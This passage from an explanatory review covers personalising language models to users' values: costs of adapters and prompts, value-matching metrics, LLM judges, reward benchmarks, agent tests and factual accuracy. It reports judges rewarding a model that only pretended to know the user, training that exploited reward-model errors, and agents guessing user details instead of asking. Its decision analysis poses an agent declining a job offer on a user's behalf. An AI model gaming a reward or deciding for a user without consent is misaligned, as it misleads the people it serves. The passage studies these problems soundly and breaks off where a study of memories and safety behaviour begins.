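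| News headlines (overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles (overlap) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (overlap) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures, two per task, but some of its leads were small. The product task had only 112 test ratings, and the best competing method had an average error of 0.172. LINEUP's total error across all 112 ratings was about two stars lower than that method's.

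The eight-number code raised film-tagging accuracy only slightly, from 63.4% without it to 63.9% when it was calculated from the user's history and 64.5% after the training steps. Choosing the candidate adapters at random, instead of from the user's history, lowered accuracy to 49.7%, so most of the personal information enters through the history.

LINEUP's large shared part makes it expensive for a few users and cheap for many. Private adapters need a shared part of 12.6 MB and 8.39 MB for each user, so the two methods take equal space when

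12.6 + 8.39 × users = 151.2

The two methods would take equal space at 16.5 users, so LINEUP takes less with 17 or more. PerFit is a more compact method that stores 1.57 MB per user, and LINEUP takes less space than PerFit only with 95 or more users. The news task had 49 test users, so PerFit took less space there.

These results provide little evidence about values, because all six tasks test habits and tastes, such as how someone words a headline or rates a product. People's values may overlap more or less than their film tags do, so the 54% to 68% range may not apply to values. Sui and colleagues trained a separate bank for each task. A general assistant would need many banks or one that works across tasks, which they leave for future work.

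### The time it takes to add a user

Cao and colleagues measured how long an A800, a data-centre chip, takes to fit a model to one person's past headlines.

| Method | 10 headlines | 100 headlines | 200 headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapter | 4.2 s | 37.7 s | 76.2 s |
| Personal prefix | 1.3 s | 9.8 s | 19.3 s |
| Adapter assembled from other users' adapters | 0.6 s | 2.6 s | 4.6 s |

For a million users with 200 headlines each, one chip would need about 880 days to train private adapters and 220 days to train prefixes. A hundred chips would take about nine days for the adapters and two for the prefixes.

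A user's adapter has to be updated as the person changes. Kim and Kim reduce the computation this takes by training on only 30% of new interactions, choosing those that are plausible under the base model but that the adapter doesn't yet predict well. Training on this 30% also produced text that overlapped more with the user's own than training on everything did. The overlap scores were 0.324 and 0.300 for research abstracts, and 0.313 and 0.309 for product reviews. Selecting the interactions uses some of the computation saved, because the system has to run the model with and without the adapter on every new interaction.

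Memory is more limited on phones. High-end phones have 12 to 16 GB for everything they run, and the weights of one typical phone model take 3.2 GB even after compression. Training needs much more memory than answering, so Augenstein and colleagues consider it infeasible to train private adapters on a phone. Their hypernetwork generates an adapter without training on the phone. It uses the language model already there to read examples of the user's writing, and the phone can delete the extra parts once the adapter is generated. On product reviews and Reddit posts, the generated adapters brought the output closer to the user's own writing for more than three quarters of users in almost every setup. However, the researchers compare resource demands using ratings such as "low" and "highest", which don't show how long a user would wait or how much battery the method would use.

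A value profile needs no training for a new user. The woman's scores take effect as soon as she supplies them, and the main requirement is the time she spends on the questionnaire.

### The cost of each request

A profile in the prompt takes up very little storage, but the model has to process it with every request. If a million users each send 20 requests a day with a 400-token profile, the profiles add 8 billion input tokens daily. At $1 per million input tokens, this costs $8,000 a day, or 0.8 cents per user.

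A system can lower this cost by caching the internal results of reading the profile and reusing them for the next request. Many providers charge less for cached tokens. But the cached results take up a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B produces 65,536 numbers for each token it reads, so a cached 400-token profile takes about 52 MB, six times as much as a private adapter. Systems therefore tend to keep these results for a limited time, and if someone spreads 20 requests over a day, they may often expire between requests. Caching also works only if the profile stays the same and comes before the request. A prompt that lists only the target values changes from one request to the next, so it benefits less.

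The developer could reduce token use further by including the profile only when it matters. Requests for personal advice made up 92 of the 10,000 in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's sample. If only those requests needed the profile, the 8 billion daily tokens would fall to about 74 million. The system would need a way to recognise such requests with little computation, and it would miss values that matter in other kinds of request.

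Best-of-N selection costs much more because the model has to write N responses instead of one. If an ordinary response is 400 tokens long, the million users receive 8 billion output tokens a day. Choosing the best of ten responses raises the number generated to 80 billion. The extra 72 billion is nine times as many tokens as the profiles add. Providers also usually charge more per token for output than for input, and a reward model has to read all ten responses.

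In Cao and colleagues' measurements, Llama-3.1-8B took 108 milliseconds to read a 1,024-token prompt and begin its answer, then 29 milliseconds for each token it wrote. At that speed, a 400-token profile adds roughly 40 milliseconds, too little to notice. Best-of-N selection would make the user wait about 12 seconds, even if the system wrote all ten responses at the same time, because it can't show any of them until they are finished and scored. Choosing target values would delay the response by about three seconds if a model of the same speed wrote out 19 relevance scores in 100 tokens. A smaller model could do this faster.

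Tan and colleagues measured the average time per request for several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Time per request |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 32 ms |
| Private adapter | 36 ms |
| Adapter written by the hypernetwork | 40 ms |
| Summary of the user in the prompt | 67 ms |
| Whole history in the prompt | 462 ms |

Their tasks mostly have short answers, so the differences would be a smaller share of the total time when the system writes long advice. The personal prefix is also fast. With 1,000 past records, Cao and colleagues calculated the part of it that depends on the request in about one millisecond.

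Kim and Kim's system uses more computation for each request. When it finds a past interaction similar enough to the request, it runs the model twice for every token, once with relevant past interactions in the prompt and once without, and averages the two sets of probabilities. That happened for 92% of abstracts but 41% of product reviews. For reviews, skipping the second run when there was no close match saved computation and improved overlap with the user's text from 0.319 to 0.326, because many past reviews were irrelevant. But in a smaller test on abstracts, cutting the second run from 91% of the decoding to 33% lowered overlap from 0.350 to 0.330, close to the 0.324 of the adapter alone.

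### Exchanging data for computation

Training on other people's data can replace some of the data a system needs from the user. On the news task, LINEUP sorted 80.6% of articles correctly with one past article from each user, while private adapters reached 80.1% with each user's whole history, which averaged 220 articles. LINEUP's shared part, trained on data from 274 other people, therefore slightly more than made up for the missing articles. Variety among the training users also helps. When Tan and colleagues drew their training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10, the hypernetwork's classification score for users unlike any in the training data rose from 0.51 to 0.56.

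Computation at the time of the request can likewise replace training. Putting one relevant past article in the prompt worked better than training a private adapter for sorting news, but worse for tagging films. Best-of-N selection also leaves the language model unchanged, and generates extra responses instead.

Whether a private adapter or a longer prompt takes less computing time depends on how often a person uses the system. Training an adapter on 200 headlines takes 76 seconds, and in Tan and colleagues' measurements an adapter saves 31 milliseconds per request compared with a summary in the prompt. The time saved would equal the training time after about 2,450 requests, or four months at 20 a day. Compared with putting the whole history in the prompt, it would take only nine days. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies that used different models.

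The prompt's advantage over the adapter is much larger for values. If only requests for personal advice need the profile, a person who sends 20 requests a day makes one such request every five or six days. At that rate, the adapter would take more than 36 years to save as much computation as its training used.

More computation can't make up for having nobody like the user in the shared training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect both hypernetworks and examples in the prompt to fall short for such people, and think only training on their own data is likely to help much. Users whose values differ most from other people's could therefore need the most computing resources, unless they can explain those values in a few sentences that the model interprets correctly.

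## Testing whether the behaviour matches the person's values

Suppose the system has answered the woman's question about the job abroad. To test whether the answer fits her values, a developer could compare the values it expresses with her value profile, ask her to choose between it and an ordinary answer, or check whether its reasoning supports its recommendation.

### What each measure misses

The usual way to compare values is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose the response urges her to take the job and mentions her father only briefly. In the table, rank 1 is the strongest value.

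| Value | Her ranking | Response's ranking | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Self-direction | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 0 |

For *n* values ranked without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here it is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. A response that ranked the four values in her order would score 1 whether it advised her to go or to stay, even if it had the facts wrong.

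The correlation also doesn't measure how much more one value matters than another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes this into account by comparing her scores and the response's scores as proportions, *P* and *Q*. It is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of *P* and *Q* from their midpoint, and it is 0 when the proportions are identical.

The person whose values are being modelled can choose between responses herself, but she may pick one because it is shorter, kinder or what she was hoping for. Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided this measure because it mixes the fit to her values with other qualities. A high score for reasoning doesn't establish that fit either, since a response can argue well for something she doesn't care about.

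Researchers often don't separate these measures. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with values, of which 79% didn't explain what values are and 82% used preferences in their place. The paper proposes a scale for another measure, whether users feel that a system reflects their values.

### An experiment with 152 value profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh have run the fullest test of value profiles so far. They started with a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. They grouped these people by their highest value and took eight from each of the 19 groups, choosing profiles as different from one another as possible. The 152 profiles therefore belong to real people but are not typical of the population. For example, eight belong to people who put power over others first,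 which few people do.

Language models wrote 1,501 first-person scenarios, about 12 for each of 132 pairs of values from different groups on Schwartz's circle. In one, a festival organiser wants to stage a wind-sports show but worries about harming a recovering seagrass bed. Each scenario ends with an open question and comes with two short answers, one for each value.

The researchers used most of the scenarios to make training pairs for the steering vectors and adapters, 132 to tune the steering, and another 132 for the final test. With 152 profiles, the final test produced 20,064 responses for each personalised method. The unadapted model doesn't use a profile, so it wrote ten responses per scenario.

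The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested four prompts, which gave the model no information about the person, demographic facts (age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity), the whole value profile, or only the target values and the relevant values the person ranks low. They also tested steering vectors and adapters, with and without the fourth prompt.

GPT-4o-mini rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly each response expressed each of the 19 values. Its instructions were to rate the recommendation and reasoning, and to give no credit for merely naming a value. The comparison with the person's profile used only the values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o rated the logic from 1 to 5, based on whether the reasons came from the facts in the request, supported the recommendation and dealt with the main trade-off.

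| Method | Rank correlation with profile | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographic facts | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Target values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Steering and target values | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
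| Adapter | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Adapter and target values | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Demographic facts added almost nothing. The rise from 0.131 to 0.522 must come from the profiles, because no response that ignores the person could match 152 such different rankings well. The match is still far from complete, as the overlap between the person's top value and the response's top value rose from 0.22 to only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

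Selecting target values gave a correlation 0.08 higher than giving the whole profile, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that focusing on the relevant values is what matters. But when they removed the low-ranked values from the targeted prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of responses, about the same as for the whole profile. Much of the advantage may come from telling the model which values to give lower priority.

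Logic scores fell as the match improved, from 4.00 to 3.41 with the adapter and the prompt, and to 3.16 with steering and the prompt. On the judge's scale, 3 means the reasoning mostly supports the recommendation but is incomplete or somewhat generic. A developer who cares about both the match and the logic could reasonably choose the targeted prompt alone, which lowers the logic score by only 0.19 points.

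Results for other models strengthen the case for prompting. On Qwen3 8B, the targeted prompt scored 0.541, and adding an adapter raised the score only to 0.593. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers could only prompt, scored 0.064 without information, 0.214 with the whole profile and 0.354 with target values.

### People who put power or achievement first

The averages hide large differences between people. The table shows rank correlations for the eight people in each group, on the main model.

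| Person's highest value | No information | Whole profile | Target values | Adapter and target values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power–dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power–resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The strongest method matches someone who puts dominance first about as well as a simple prompt matches someone who puts nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe power and achievement as the hardest values to steer towards, and suggest that these values go against the model's helpful and cautious defaults.

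For power, though, the starting correlation explains most of the gap. The strongest method raised the correlation by 0.45 for dominance and 0.52 for resources, compared with 0.37 for both caring and nature. Achievement had the smallest rise, at 0.32. Each group had eight people, so small differences mean little.

Logic scores were also lower for personal values such as achievement and self-direction. With the targeted prompt, responses averaged 3.68 when both targets were personal and 3.86 when both were social. With steering added, the average for personal targets fell to 2.78. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marked responses down for emphasising values it disfavoured, because the prompt changes only which values a response emphasises. But a change of emphasis can also damage reasoning, as in their example of the artist's residency, where the response with the targeted prompt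 treated the neighbours' care as already arranged, although the request did not say so.

### What human readers noticed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked both judges against people. In the study of logic, 52 participants gave 549 ratings using the judge's rubric. Their average ratings were 4.10 for the ordinary responses, 4.04 for those with the targeted prompt and 3.88 for those with the adapter and prompt. The judge's scores for the same responses were 3.97, 3.88 and 3.41. People's ratings therefore showed a much smaller fall in quality than the judge's.

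According to the paper, the judge agreed with people twice as well as people agreed with each other. But both scores are low, at 0.21 for the judge and 0.10 for people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many responses may still be useful, but a single logic score is weak evidence about the advice it rates.

The second study is more important, because it tested whether people could see the change in values. Fifty-one participants each read ten responses, half of them ordinary and half written with the targeted prompt. They rated, from 1 to 6, how much each response emphasised three relevant values and three irrelevant ones.

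| Values rated | Ordinary response | With targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The two targets | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The prompt raised the ratings of the target values by 0.19 points and left the others unchanged. Readers already rated the target values 1.2 points above irrelevant ones in ordinary responses, so personalisation widened that gap by only about a sixth, a difference the woman with the job offer might not notice.

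The researchers tested only the targeted prompt in this study, because an adapter also changes a response's style, which could have distracted readers. The stronger methods may have more visible effects, but the study can't show whether they do.

People's ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.48. This may overstate how well the judge ranks the relevant values, because half the values rated were irrelevant and so easier to tell apart from the rest.

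### A judge built on the same theory

The main score depends on Schwartz's theory at every stage. The questionnaire describes the person in the theory's terms, the prompt contains its definitions, and language models used those definitions to label the adapters' training pairs. The judge checks responses for the same 19 values. A response could score well by paraphrasing the definition of caring, even if the woman would not recognise it as what she means by care.

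The test can also miss errors in choosing the relevant values, because the same classifier helps select the targets and determines which values count in the score. If it fails to detect caring in her question, the system won't target caring, and the score won't fall when the response leaves it out.

The test can still fail, as the weak results for demographic facts and for people who value power show. It gives good evidence that a system can turn a profile into text in which another model finds roughly the intended priorities. It doesn't show whether the person would find the same priorities there, and neither human study measured whether participants thought a response reflected their own values.

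A more independent test would give her three unlabelled responses, one written for her profile, one for a stranger's and one for nobody in particular. She would say which best reflected what she cares about and, separately, which she would rather receive. If she couldn't tell the response written for her profile from the one written for the stranger's, a high rank correlation would be of little use to her.

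### Language models standing in for users

Other research shows why such a test needs the actual person. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students made 419 comparisons between responses, choosing the one that better suited a written profile. A language-model judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time. So a model can apply a profile much as an outsider would, but because the students weren't the people profiled, the result doesn't show whether those people would have chosen the same responses.

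Judges do much worse at predicting what users themselves think. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied people who received personalised research reports. Four judges saw the same material as the users, including the users' papers and highlights, along with six examples. The judges were no better at predicting whether users would be satisfied than a rule that always gives the more common answer.

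One reason is that judges reward the appearance of personalisation. When *APM* (2026) told a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user, the model's personalisation score rose by 369%. A larger model also scored 16% to 30% higher on personalisation than a smaller one, although neither knew anything about the user. A response that opened with "Knowing how much family means to you" might therefore impress a judge without giving the woman better advice.

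*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalisation using real users' conversations and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People judged the personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely rated them better. The models also marked 20% to 40% more personal facts as relevant to a request than people did. The conversations came from existing collections, so the people judging were not the users. The study therefore shows that readers often see no improvement from personalisation, but it does not establish whether the users would have rejected it.

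### Rewarding the right response

A reward model is another way to test a response, if it can identify what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* measures this ability with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them.

Human annotators rated how well each answer met the user's criteria, from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. Both sets of answers scored high on general quality, but the rejected ones scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness.

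The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 67% to 74%, and GPT-5.1 reached 65% to 71%. In the main test, the models had to guess from the question and the two answers, without any personal information, so these figures don't measure how well they use it.

They beat chance partly because many personal criteria are also good general advice. In one example, the user wanted help communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer recommended a structured conversation, while the rejected one gave only technical suggestions. Most readers would probably choose the preferred answer too.

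With the user's profile and true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. Simply adding the user's past questions made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those questions into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. This fits earlier evidence that models apply stated values more reliably than they infer them.

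### Reward accuracy and the quality of responses

Even an accurate reward model may not lead to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* tested this in two ways with six reward models. In the first test, a small Qwen model wrote 16 responses to each question and the reward model chose one. The second test used the reward model's scores to train the Qwen model. Another language model then scored the resulting responses from 0 to 1 against each user's criteria. The figures are averages over the three subject areas.

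| Reward model | Accuracy | Quality, best of 16 | Quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best responses, but the least accurate produced the second best, by a small margin. The rank correlation between accuracy and quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for training. The paper calls its benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform, but these figures don't support that. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The two older benchmarks in the comparison had lower correlations, between 0.03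 and 0.14.

Much of the mismatch comes from one model, InternLM2 1.8B. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Accuracy may usually be a fair guide, with occasional large exceptions, but five models are too few to tell.

Training with two of the six reward models left the Qwen model worse than it was before. The researchers had set the penalty for moving away from the original model to zero, so nothing limited how far training could exploit the reward models' errors.

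Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts correct choices between two prepared answers, while best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of the language model's own responses.

Reward models that aren't personalised have the same problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. A developer who has made a personal reward model more accurate therefore still has to test the responses it selects.

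### Choosing a model for each user

A system can also personalise by routing, which means sending each request to the language model that suits the user best. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated how much routing could achieve, using about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses.

Their statistical model gives each response a utility that depends on its accuracy, 13 style features (such as length and tables) and which language model wrote it. A user's weight on each feature is the average weight plus a personal deviation. They use the votes to estimate how widely these deviations vary. As in the Bradley-Terry rule, the difference in utility between two responses determines the chance that the user prefers one to the other.

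The researchers drew 1,000 simulated users from these estimates and collected ten language models' responses to 4,916 requests. The baseline always returned the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

| Method | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten responses for the average user | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten for this user, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
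| Pick the best of ten for this user, with tastes known | 65% |
| Tell Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes in the prompt | 68% |
| Pick from six models' ordinary and prompted responses | 77% |

The last two results come from a subset of 100 requests. On that subset, picking the best of ten responses for the user also won 65% of the time. Stating the user's tastes in the prompt therefore did about as well as choosing among ten models, and it required one response instead of ten. The prompt contained at most four instructions, such as to keep answers concise.

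Unlike many others, this study also tests the tailored responses on a different person. Responses written for one simulated user were clearly better than ordinary responses for that user, but slightly worse for a different user. The improvement therefore came from matching the user, not from a prompt that improves every response.

But Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. The same statistical model describes the users' tastes and scores the results, so the test is circular in the same way as the value experiment. If the model is wrong about what people like, both the choice of response and the predicted win rate will be wrong.

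It also assumes tastes are stable. Arena rarely links votes by the same person over time, so the estimates can't separate lasting differences between people from day-to-day changes in what one person wants. Eldagla and colleagues looked at repeated choices by the same people and found no lasting personal differences that their method could use. If the same is true of Arena's users, much of the predicted gain would disappear.

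Nearly all the gain from stating tastes in the prompt came from links, emoji, tables and length. Links alone accounted for 42%, and the statistical model scores a link the same whether or not it works. If links had no value, the prompt's win rate would fall to 61%. The study is useful evidence about personalising style, but preferences about formatting have no bearing on questions such as whether someone should leave her father.

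### Current models and agents that act

Few studies have tested recent frontier models on personal values. The main value experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and studies of newer models mostly measure preferences or personal facts. Newer models may follow a value profile much better, or their safety training may make them less likely to follow certain values.

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, have begun to include personalisation. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents control of a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a record of 3,051 past events in one invented user's life. The 130 tasks left out details. When asked to book "my usual restaurant", for example, the agent could find the restaurant in the user's history but had to ask about the time and the number of guests.

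Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding fully on 47.7% of tasks. It completed 91.6% of the required operations but got only 69.4% of the decisions that depended on the user right. The agents asked too few questions, and even the best obtained only 44% of the details that only the user could supply. The other agents often guessed or accepted an app's default.

More history helped agents infer habits but did not solve this problem. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 34% of the missing details with no history and 21% with the full history. Agents also made more mistakes when the user's instructions departed from past behaviour or when recent habits had changed. The woman's years of solo travel bookings could lead an agent to overlook that she now needs to get home at short notice.

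Having the agent ask questions before it starts raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39% to 54%, and the share of missing details it obtained from 26% to 85%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. An agent that asks about everything would be tiresome when booking a restaurant, but more acceptable before it replies to her prospective employer.

Two other papers score what agents do. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) checks the final action, such as the details entered in a food order, against the user's hidden preferences, so an agent gets no credit for only describing them. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) tests customer-service agents and scores agreement with an assigned profile separately from task success. Its method raised agreement by 0.28 over the unpersonalised agent and tied for the highest task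 success.

These tests cover preferences and habits but not conflicts between values. A test of values might have an agent reply to the woman's prospective employer, choosing whether to accept, decline or ask for six months. The reply would be easy to record, but researchers couldn't tell from a value profile alone whether it was right, so she would still have to judge it.

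## Cases in which the value model should not decide: uncertainty, questions of fact and fixed rules

Suppose the woman lets an AI agent answer her prospective employer. The agent predicts from her value profile that she would decline. It could send the refusal now or ask her first.

### When to ask and when to act

Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced the assistance game, a mathematical model of this situation, in 2016. A person and a system share the goal of getting the person what she wants, but only she knows directly what that is. The system starts with probabilities for what she might want and revises them as it observes her choices and answers. It has a reason to ask her questions because it treats the score from a fitted reward as evidence about the goal, whereas a system that simply maximises that score treats it as the goal itself.

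Say the right reply is worth 10 to her and the wrong one costs her 20, because she may not get the offer back. Asking costs 1 for the interruption and reveals the answer. If *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, acting at once is worth on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Asking is always worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting is better only if 30*p* − 20 is more than 9, so *p* must exceed 29/30, or about 97%.

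| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.5 | 9 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 9 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9 |

Personalised models correctly predict about 65% of people's choices between responses in the PRISM dataset. Their accuracy on job offers may differ, but an agent that was right about only 65% of offers would do more harm than one that sent nothing.

The agent should act without asking if its probability of being right is above 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the gap in value between a right and a wrong choice. The penalty is 1 and the gap here is 30, so the threshold is about 97%. For a restaurant booking with a gap of 3, the threshold is about 67%. With a gap below 2, the agent should never ask when there are two options, because the more likely one is always at least 50% likely to be right.

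Real answers are less reliable than this. If she gives the reply she would later stand by only 90% of the time, following her answer is worth 30 × 0.9 − 20 − 1 = 6, and the agent should act on its own when it is more than about 87% confident in its prediction. So the less sure she is, the less confidence the agent needs under this calculation to decide for her, which seems wrong for a decision like this one.

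OpenAI's current Model Spec takes a different view. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it says that a model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under that rule, an agent that is 98% confident she would decline still may not decline for her. The calculation can include this rule by subtracting a further 2 points whenever the agent decides without her. Acting without asking is then worth at most 8 points, so the agent always asks.

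The method also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. If the agent reports 98% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it scores two points less on average each time it acts than if it had asked. A value profile ranks her priorities but doesn't give the probability that she would choose either reply. Asking also may not reveal an option that the agent hasn't considered. If it asks her only whether to accept or decline, it may not learn that she wants six months to decide.

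### Values that change and profiles that need correcting

An answer she gives today may be wrong next year. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of her wishes and there is a 1% chance each month that they reverse. After two months its confidence has fallen to about 96%, below the threshold, so it should ask again. The 1% is invented, and the true rate probably differs between values and between people.

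When her answers change, the system has to work out why. Her values may have changed, or the old profile may have been wrong. Her father may also have recovered, in which case the system should update the facts and leave the profile alone. Or the system may have caused the change itself. If it has spent a year advising her to put caring first, her new answers partly reflect that advice. A system rewarded for predicting her correctly could also gain by making her more predictable, though this is a theoretical concern, not a measured effect of value profiles.

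How easily she can correct or withdraw a profile depends on its form. If she deletes her 19 scores, the system can stop using them from the next response. She can delete a private adapter but can't edit it. If her choices also helped to train parts that all users share, such as base reward functions or a hypernetwork, those parts will still reflect her choices after her file is deleted. Removing that influence exactly would mean retraining them without her data. European data protection law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in many circumstances, erased, so a developer needs to know where every copy is, including in logs and caches.

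It would help to date each entry and record whether the person stated it or the system inferred it. The system should also record what it has built from each entry, so that withdrawing "puts family first" also removes any adapter that a hypernetwork generated from it.

### Questions of fact

Her father's chance of recovery doesn't depend on her values, so the system should give her and her brother the same estimate. Several experiments suggest that personal information can change such answers.

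Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested models on multiple-choice questions with known answers from three standard tests. They asked each question with and without a relevant user preference in the prompt, such as a liking for concise answers, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B lost 5% of their correct answers, GPT-4o mini lost 11.5% and Mistral 7B lost 26%.

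These figures count only losses, but a change to the prompt can also turn wrong answers into right ones. A second measure takes the questions a model answered correctly in at least one of the two conditions and gives the share it answered correctly in only one. For GPT-4.1 this share was above 8%, which implies that the model gained at least three correct answers for every 100 it had before. Its net loss was therefore under two in 100, much smaller than the figure that counts only losses.

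The harm depended on the preference and the question. A preference for brevity could make a model skip reasoning steps that a hard question needed. On short questions about common misconceptions, preferences for context or practical examples did more harm than preferences for brevity. Asking the models to reason step by step or criticise their own answers gave mixed results.

The paper's remedy is to have one model call answer without seeing the preference and a second adapt that answer to the preference. The share of responses that were either wrong or failed to follow the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B, and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral 8x7B.

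A user's conversation history can reduce a model's factual accuracy more than a stated preference can. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, combined the long conversation histories of 500 users with 500 factual questions and 500 personal questions that only the history could answer. They chose factual questions on topics close to each user's past conversations because confusion was most likely there. Three models, tested with four ways of supplying the history, answered only 9% to 40% of the factual questions correctly.

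This remedy changes the model's internal states. A small classifier reads the activations in one late layer and estimates whether the history is distorting a factual answer. One version removes the history's effect on those activations whenever the estimate passes a threshold. Another only steers them gently, towards the pattern for factual answers or for personal answers. A third steers gently when the estimated risk is low and removes the effect when it is high. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with a summary of the user in the prompt.

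| Version | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, no remedy | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Remove the history's effect | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Steer gently | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Combine the two | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The combined version restores most of the factual accuracy and barely worsens the personal answers. But the low starting figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers told the models to answer from the chat history or the summary, even though they had picked factual questions that the history couldn't answer, so some errors may come from following a bad instruction. The classifier was also trained on questions that were clearly either factual or personal, but the woman's question about the job is both.

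Sun and colleagues also tested whether errors spread to the people who rely on the system. Small language models played students, and larger ones taught them the answers to 100 questions. Students with a personalised teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with a standard one. This comparison is weak because the standard teachers were instructed to explain in detail, step by step, while the personalised ones were instructed to answer concisely from the chat history. The shorter explanations could account for much of the difference.

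Accuracy may also differ between groups of users. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which one model answered 54% of objective questions correctly when playing a Trump supporter and 62% when playing an Obama supporter. Part of the gap may come from the model acting out a stereotype rather than giving such users worse answers. Nguyen and colleagues propose training the model on answers for many social groups at once. The model earns reward for correct answers and for suiting each group's style, and loses reward when its correctness for one group differs from the average across groups. They report smaller gaps and better accuracy.

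For the woman's question, the simplest precaution is to have the system look up her father's prognosis and the visa rules without access to her profile, then use the profile only to advise her based on those facts. Answering the whole question without the profile and adapting the answer afterwards would suit her less well, because her values should affect the recommendation itself. Even with this separation, the system can still present the facts selectively. A response can quote the right survival rate in a footnote and fill the page with hopeful cases, so a developer would have to check which facts the personalised version leaves out.

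### Stored memories and safety behaviour

Rules against helping with serious harm should hold whatever the system knows about a user. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five language models memories drawn from ten invented users' ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored these conversations and retrieved three memories for each request. The researchers then sent harmful requests from established safety tests, with and without the memories, and used a classifier to assess whether each response gave harmful help.

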